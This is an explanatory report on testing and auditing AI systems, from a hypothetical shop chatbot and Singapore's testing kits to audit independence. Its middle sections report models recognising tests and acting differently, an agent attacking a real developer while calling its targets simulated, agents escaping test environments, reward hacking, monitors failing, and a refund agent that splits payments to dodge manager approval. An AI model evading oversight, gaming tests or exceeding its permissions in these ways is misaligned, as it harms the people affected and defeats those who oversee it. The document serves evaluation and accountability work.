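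Whether the shop's chatbot passes with 50 clean answers depends on what the auditor presumes. Suppose the rule is that the chatbot may leak an address on no more than 1% of prompts like these. If the auditor presumes that the chatbot complies, it passes, since nothing in the 50 answers counts against it. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't, it fails, because ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 clean answers.

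## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

Every test before release relies on the assumption that the system will behave the same way in use. For example, the shop assumes that a chatbot that protected addresses from its testers will also protect them from strangers. Even a large test with well-chosen prompts can mislead, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or the chatbot and its users may change after the test. If the shop turns the chatbot into an agent, the agent may also reach the right result through steps that nobody checked.

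### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

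Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company. Questions whose wording works well for one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. What a model writes in its reasoning gives a lower bound. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them.

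### The replay of a real incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. During the test, Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, tried to attack a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. The attempt failed. The model's reasoning included a statement that the people it was targeting were simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode for UK AISI with a simulated internet. They went back to just before the attack, edited the model's summary of its work so far to include evidence that the maintainer was real, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would do harm. Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds when about four pieces of evidence had been added, but it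 still attacked in every run with 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A benchmark such as ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, may therefore poorly predict what the model does in the middle of a long task.

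The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. They also found more of this awareness in newer Anthropic models in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

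Both explanations may be partly right, and the attack rate alone can't separate them. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of both tests and real conversations, it misbehaves 8% of the time in each. Suppose a new version suspects a test in 80% of tests but still only 20% of real conversations. Its rate of misbehaviour falls to 2% in tests but stays at 8% in use.

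A tester could compare the runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots in simulation, made this comparison. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it mentioned a test and 39% of the others. If it had mentioned a test in a third of the episodes, its overall rate would have been 34%, which would only slightly understate the 39% rate in episodes without a mention.

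That comparison isn't conclusive, because the episodes that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways, and the model may have had suspicions it didn't write down. In one SayDo episode, a model reasoned that the correct response to a hazardous instruction might be to refuse, guessed that the test called for pouring the liquid anyway, and poured it. Researchers with white-box access can go further by altering the internal activity associated with awareness. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, this changed how safely the model behaved.

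Bad test results are also ambiguous, because a model that believes its target is simulated may see no harm in attacking it. In August, UK AISI's researchers were not yet sure to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The replay suggests that Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated was at least partly an excuse. For example, it often took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported that belief. Honest mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that the situation is fake.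 That seems right, since Mythos 5 had also said that a real person was simulated.

### Making tests harder to recognise

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two sources of a model's awareness that it is being tested, an unrealistic environment and the task itself. Testers can make the environment more realistic by using a real product's instructions and tools, or by replaying real conversations. When Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations, their models showed about as much awareness as in real use, and far less than in traditional tests.

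Replayed conversations are imperfect copies of real ones because they contain replies from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the older model's style affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they regenerated its last nine messages.

The shop could test its chatbot with real customers' messages, after removing their personal details, and a copy of its order system filled with invented customers. A request for a stranger's address would still look suspicious, as it would in any setting. But the chatbot should refuse that request from a real person too, so suspicion distorts this test less than it would a test of how an agent behaves when it appears to be unobserved.

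*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so in live traffic. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where Beam's developer expected a difference because the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The shop may not be able to repeat this check, since suppliers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it.

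A model can look better in a more realistic test. *Improving Evaluation Realism* cites an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. The drop could mean that the earlier, less realistic tests exaggerated the danger, or only that the new test was easier to pass because it nudged the agents less.

### When the system or its users change

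A test result applies only to the chatbot with the model, system prompt, documents and tools it had on the day of the test, and only to people who use it roughly as the testers did. IMDA advises retesting after significant changes, but the shop has to work out how each change affects its evidence.

| Change | Example at the shop | Can it reuse the old prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model | The supplier replaces the model | Yes, all of them |
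| New instruction | The chatbot may offer discounts to unhappy customers | Yes, plus some about discounts |
| New tool | The chatbot can issue refunds | Only in part, because mistakes now cost money and refunds may be biased |
| New users | The shop starts selling in Malaysia | Only in part, because customers will write in colloquial Malay and ask about different rules |

The last two changes are easier to mishandle. If a shop reran its old tests after adding the refund tool, it could get the same good score as before without having tested any refunds.

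A company that retests only when its supplier announces a new model would also miss many changes in behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during the life of one GPT-5-series model than when the next was released. OpenAI updated the system prompt during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

The test copy of a system can also differ from the live one. OpenAI's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the rewards used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The error seems to have arisen mainly because the replay didn't fully reproduce the live model's conditions. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

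Differences between old and new conversations mattered less, but both sets of conversations came from successive versions of the same product. The shop shouldn't expect the effect to be as small when it enters a new country.

### Checking how an agent reached its result

Suppose the shop now lets the chatbot issue refunds by itself, except that a manager must approve any refund above $200. A customer is owed $300. The chatbot issues two refunds of $150 and tells the customer everything is settled. The customer got the right amount, so a test that checked only the outcome would pass the chatbot, even though it evaded the shop's main safeguard.

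Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that handles each step correctly 98% of the time will complete only about two-thirds of 20-step tasks without an error, if errors are independent. Some agents notice and repair their own mistakes, but a repair can do damage too, as when an agent trying to undo a refund cancels the wrong order.

Public bodies were already working on this problem before Singapore published its guide. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, whose participants included Canada, the European Union, Kenya and South Korea. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Its main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, and one concern was that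 tests that check only the final answer can miss how the agent reached it. Teo made the same point in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) and added that systems of several agents would be much more complex to test.

IMDA's October 2026 Starter Kit for agents has four steps, according to AsiaOne:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the results and logs.
4. Keep monitoring the agent, and test it again.

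January's kit for chatbots and similar applications put monitoring and retesting at the end of the step on analysing results. The new kit treats them as a separate step, which makes sense for a system that can take actions based on its mistakes.

More importantly, Chee reports that the kit also has testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. At the shop, the log of tool calls would show two payments to one customer within a minute. It would also show whether the agent had opened other customers' orders, even if it never mentioned them in its reply.

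The shop has to write down the agent's permissions before it can test them. If the rule is only that refunds above $200 need approval, two $150 refunds on the same order technically comply. The tester would have to ask the manager whether the limit applies to each payment or each order, and the shop could then build that limit into the payment system.

The kit builds on a framework for governing agents that Singapore published in January 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, lists accuracy across the whole task, policy adherence and tool use as things to test. The framework also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular checks that the approvers are still effective. A manager who approves every refund without reading the request provides little protection, and a test of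 the agent alone wouldn't reveal that.

Logs only record what the agent did in the situations the tester set up, and someone has to read them. If the shop uses a judge model to read them, it has to measure the judge's errors again, because a judge that is good at spotting rude replies may be bad at spotting a misused permission.

### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their agents had also hacked other organisations.

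UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards to find out what they could do. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

These rates don't show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. The news site Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left some of the tasks with no apparent solution, and that UK AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. The institute said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But real users also give agents impossible tasks and forget to mention limits. The shop's agent will probably encounter a customer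 who demands a refund for an order that isn't in the system, so its test should include that case.

Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. In four of them, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given Claude access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Anyone running such a test therefore needs to check directly that the environment is isolated, even if a specialist built it.

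Testers can also overlook an incident in their own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed. A scan of that set found the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

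UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and it has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. For the shop, that means testing the refund agent with invented customers and a payment system that can't move money.

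However, safer environments may be easier for models to recognise. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI simulated every action, so the test could not harm anyone. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But when Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident, GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation too often for them to trust conclusions from its results, so they left those results out. Testers of the most capable models need environments that are both isolated and convincing, and UK AISI is still working on this.

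### Monitoring after release

IMDA's January kit mainly covers testing before release, but it describes monitoring after release as essential. Monitoring avoids some of the problems with testing because real users write the prompts and there is no test for the model to recognise.

Suppose the shop reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a week. After four weeks without a failure, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of its conversations go wrong in a way its reviewers would notice. A large test could give a tighter limit, but this one applies to the shop's actual customers. The shop should also read every complaint, although it can't use complaints to estimate the failure rate, since many customers never complain and some never find out that the answer was wrong.

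Monitoring can also show how well the test predicted real use. Williams and colleagues recorded their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, which they measured in the same way. The shop could write down the error rate it expects from its test and compare it with the rate in the conversations it reads. If the actual rate is much higher, the shop should add the questions that were answered wrongly to its next test.

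Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. A shop can apologise for giving a customer the wrong refund period, but it can't take back a leaked address. For agents, developers therefore use monitors designed to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Typically, a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning.

These monitors can fail for the same reason testers can. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the incidents Anthropic investigated, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

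The shop can enforce some limits in other software, so it doesn't have to rely on its agent's explanations. If the payment system adds up all refunds on an order and holds any total above $200 until a manager approves it, the agent can't get around the limit by splitting a refund.

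## What makes a test an audit

The shop can promise its customers that no refund above $200 goes out without a manager's approval, but the customers can't inspect the payment system themselves. An audit by an independent examiner would give them better evidence than the shop's word.

A test counts as an audit if it meets four conditions:

1. The company did not choose the criteria alone.
2. The examiner is independent, so an unwelcome finding costs the examiner nothing.
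3. The examiner has enough access to check the claim in question.
4. The report has consequences, because it reaches somebody who can act on it.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To check the claim that managers read refund requests before approving them, an auditor would need to see the logs and probably talk to the managers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define audits similarly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers the companies that build the most capable models. Their definition combines outside verification of a company's safety claims, evaluation against relevant standards, and deep access to non-public information. They add that companies need strong incentives to comply with those standards.

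### Audits and legal duties

Whether the law requires a test is a separate matter from whether the test is an audit. All four combinations are possible:

| | The company's own choice | Required by law |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | The shop runs Moonshot before launch | A regulator orders every bank to run Moonshot and file the scores (an imaginary case) |
| Audit | A company hires an outside body to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001 | Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year |

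The order would ensure that all the banks ran some tests. But each bank's own staff would run them, and the regulator wouldn't know whether the staff had tried three versions of the system prompt and filed only the best result.

### A consultant who runs Moonshot

Suppose the shop pays a consultant to run Moonshot on its chatbot. This would not be an independent audit, even though the consultant is an outsider. The shop chose the risks and the thresholds, and it can relax a threshold afterwards. The consultant hopes for more work from the shop, and has enough access to estimate how often the chatbot leaks addresses but not to check the shop's procedures. If the results are bad, the shop can keep the report to itself.

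This is third-party testing, and it has some value because the consultant may know attacks that the shop's staff don't and has less reason to be biased in the chatbot's favor.

A few changes would turn the test into something close to an audit, even with the same software and prompts. The company that processes the shop's card payments could set the threshold, choose and pay the consultant, receive the report directly, and refuse to connect the refund tool until the chatbot passed.

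### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a harder case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

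METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can't check these numbers. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

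The assessment clearly meets the access condition. It does less well on criteria, because METR was estimating a quantity, so Anthropic could not pass or fail. A company under audit also should not be able to remove a topic from the audit, but partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

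METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is closer to an audit. It compares the company's statements with a criterion, although that criterion is Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

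METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In his view, the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. One member of the assessment team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

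These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that METR softened its findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey that Anthropic cited was weak evidence.

METR's account of its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is more worrying. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of any non-public information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but a developer that controls access can put pressure on an evaluator without paying it. METR said in November that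 criticising redactions could affect its future access.

The November assessment is public, but the British parliamentary committee that asked for the missing evidence has not received it. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused the request on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

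An assessment can be redacted and still be an audit. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a shortened version while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The problem here is that Anthropic alone decided who could see the evidence. Giving the committee a confidential copy would partly solve this without helping Anthropic's competitors. Until somebody with authority can see the evidence, I would call METR's work a well-informed outside evaluation rather than an audit.

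### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors' independence comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Under the state's audit system, which dates from 1996, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

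Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000.

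The trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the usual system, and the rest moved to a reformed one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, at a price the two agreed | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% without warning |
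| Pay in the second year | As before | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at some plants in the usual system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two systems. In the usual system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. In the reformed system, false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%.

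Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work in one system with its work in the other, so it didn't come from the reformed system having more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, the plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk.

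Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The researchers also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI testing. An AI company that chooses and pays its own tester gives the tester a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors were all certified, yet many filed false reports, so certifying only testers' competence may not be enough.

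Repeat checks would also be easy to adopt for some AI tests. A second firm could rerun a random 20% of the prompts on the same version of the chatbot and see whether its score differed from the first firm's by more than chance would explain. The first firm would then risk being caught if it made up or inflated its results.

This would work less well for broad judgements, such as whether the risk from a company's internal models is low. Nobody can measure that the way an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again ten days later, so a second auditor could only offer another opinion.

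Random assignment may also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms available in the trial's first year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and a developer would have to trust its assigned evaluator with trade secrets. A central fund wouldn't solve METR's problem, since METR doesn't take the developer's money. The equivalent reform would be to let somebody other than the developer decide what METR may see.

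The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. If no regulator has comparable power to act on an AI audit, better incentives might produce more honest reports without making any product safer.

### Building a profession

Singapore has started by accrediting testers. Accreditation is formal recognition that a firm is competent to do specified kinds of test. The AI Verify Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and accredited the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne reports that accreditation lasts one year and covers specific competences, so a firm qualified to test chatbots isn't necessarily qualified to test agents.

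The Foundation evaluates a firm's testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances, according to Chee. Buyers can use this evaluation to avoid incompetent firms. But the criteria don't address the problem in Gujarat, where the client could choose a lenient auditor. The Foundation is also part of IMDA, so it is not fully independent of the government's industrial policy.

Britain tried to address the problem by expanding the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, which together contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent assurance firms were still a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap promised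 government action to support them.

The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The label doesn't show whether the current government will carry out its predecessor's plan. Responsibility for AI has also moved. In September, a House of Commons committee addressed its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to an AI minister in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The committee also asks the minister whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still sufficient.

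Brundage and colleagues are concerned with a small number of developers at the frontier. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that tell readers how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve:

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company. They describe it as the peak of current practice.
- Level 2 covers the company as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements.
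- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Fortune (2026) describes Level 1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of Level 2, such as staff interviews and access to internal data, but Anthropic's power to drop a topic would not fit Level 2.

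The proposal goes further on auditor independence than Singapore's published criteria do. It calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. It also recommends urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The proposers' own funding raises a similar question. The Decoder reports that AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage launched alongside the paper, had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies.

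In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, AI companies in the United States also jointly pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The phrase "or evaluators" allows work that is not an audit.

Anthropic has given METR's staff access like that of its own employees and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chose its own evaluators, just as the factories in Gujarat chose theirs.

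### Claims that need an audit

An audit is most useful for checking whether an organisation did what it says it did. If a hospital claims that a doctor reviews every complaint about its chatbot, an auditor can pick 50 complaints at random, look for the doctor's notes and ask what changed as a result. Running Moonshot cannot show whether those reviews happened or what they changed.

An auditor can also check the tests themselves. The shop might report that its chatbot scored 96% against a threshold of 95%. Its records could show that the threshold was 98% until the day after the test, or that the shop had run the test four times and reported the best score. A reader who saw only the final report could not find this out.

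Anthropic's August risk report contained a claim that outsiders could not check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its confidential central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but only someone who had read the private version could tell how close the estimate was to two.

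Some risks also come from models that a company uses internally and never releases, so outsiders with a toolkit can't send prompts to them. METR's project with the four companies covered such models. METR concluded that in February and March 2026, AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

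An audit is still subject to the statistical limits of testing, since an auditor's 50 prompts can rule out no more than the shop's 50. Staff can also mislead an auditor, and at the levels feasible today the auditor has to take some of the company's statements on trust.

Audit findings can also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If the shop switched models in March, a leak rate measured in January would no longer apply, but January's evidence that managers read refund requests before approving them might still be valid.

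## Whether voluntary testing reduces harm

An honest test protects nobody until somebody acts on the result. A company that runs Moonshot by choice usually has no regulator like Gujarat's to fear, so the case for voluntary testing depends on what companies do of their own accord. It has four premises:

1. Companies with risky systems run the tests.
2. The tests find failures that matter.
3. The companies fix those failures or hold the product back.
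4. As a result, the systems harm fewer people.

A weakness at any one step limits how much voluntary testing can reduce harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies test the applications behind 30% of all harm, that the tests find the causes of half of that harm, that companies fix 80% of what the tests find, and that 75% of the fixes hold up in use. Harm then falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 9%. Fixing everything the tests find would increase the reduction to only about 11%, while doubling the share tested would increase it to 18%. The closest thing to evidence on the real figures comes from a pilot that Singapore ran in 2025.

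### The 2025 pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025. By May it had matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed a generative AI application with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's main report. The pilot required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, but seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

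Most of the applications had some protection against doing harm. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 kept a person in the loop.

Each company decided which risks mattered to it. Inaccuracy was the most common choice, selected for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of sector-specific rules were each selected for nine, and security and inappropriate data disclosure for three each. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

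IMDA and the Foundation wanted to learn how companies choose which risks to test for and how they design the tests, and did not ask to see the results. They therefore published a lot about methods and very little about whether the applications were safe.

### Who comes forward

The pilot covered only 17 applications, and growth since then looks slow. IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) gives a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total probably includes the pilot, since the pilot's 17 applications and the 13 newest cases add up to 30. If so, the sandbox added 13 applications in ten months, fewer than the pilot's 17 in four months.

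Moonshot could reach many more companies because anyone can download it, but there seems to be no public count of its users. For the older AI Verify toolkit, IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* mentions more than 50 companies that took an interest in the 2022 trial, but that figure doesn't show how many ran the software. Specialists may not need Moonshot much, since ten of the pilot's testers used their own platforms and the sandbox doesn't require it.

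Self-selection is the bigger problem for the first premise. A company that volunteers for outside testing is probably more careful than average, and a careless one can stay away. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) also requires each application to add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation know, so another ordinary customer chatbot might not qualify even if it were dangerous.

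Cost also keeps some companies out. During the pilot, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

Still, some volunteers have risky systems. The pilot included software that scores job candidates and an assistant for money-laundering investigators. The newest sandbox cases include a chatbot that offers children early emotional support and another that answers junior doctors' questions about medication doses. The first premise is therefore true of some risky applications, but nobody has published an estimate of what share of them.

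### What the tests found

One of the most useful findings came from Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore. Its application reads colonoscopy and tissue sample reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital had been scoring the application's summaries with a popular off-the-shelf metric. Such metrics may weight every fact equally, although a wrong polyp count can make an otherwise good summary useless.

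AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe separately checked the facts and the follow-up recommendations that an application produced from medical reports. Experts supplied the right answers for about 100 past reports, and SoftServe wrote the guidelines into a program, so it didn't need a judge model. The scores are confidential, but the Foundation reports that the application sometimes got a fact wrong and still recommended the right follow-up, because a recommendation can rest on several criteria. Testing only the recommendations would have missed those errors.

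The Foundation also reports that extracting facts one at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the facts extracted one at a time seem to have been used as the reference answers.

In the sandbox, AIDX tested a JobStreet feature that tells job seekers how well they fit an advertised job. AIDX hid harmful instructions in the profiles of invented candidates. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, the system often continued its task mechanically instead of steering away from the harmful content. AIDX also found that safety controls could be too strict, which made the advice neutral and less helpful.

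So the tests sometimes find faults that matter, but companies didn't test for some risks that they or their customers had reason to care about. Fourtitude named accuracy as one of its three main risks but didn't test it in its pilot. JobStreet's bias tests covered race, gender and language but not age, disability or marital status. A good result on a generic test doesn't make up for these omissions. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that the testers of CheckMate, a message-checking service, found benchmarks a weak guide to overall robustness.

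### What changed afterwards

The clearest example of a company acting on its test results is NCS, a technology firm with an AI assistant that rewrites existing Java programs. NCS used a scanner from the testing firm Parasoft, which checks for known types of security weakness without running the program. It scanned the original code, included the findings in the assistant's prompt, and then scanned the rewritten code. *Is AI-Refactored Code Safer and Smarter?* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that the assistant made more precise fixes when it had the findings, especially in a rough prototype of a shopping system.

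The Foundation published no count of weaknesses before or after. The same scanner found the weaknesses, supplied the feedback and checked the repairs, so weaknesses it can't detect may have remained, or the assistant may have added new ones. The case is good evidence that the company used its test results, but weaker evidence that the programs became secure.

Other case studies don't show whether testing improved the application. The plan for AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, was to run a baseline test, make improvements, and test again to see whether they had worked. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) reports that PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts, but doesn't compare the baseline with the follow-up. SoftServe suggested that the hospital's application show the passage behind each extracted fact, so that a reviewer could check it immediately. The Foundation doesn't report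 whether the hospital made that change.

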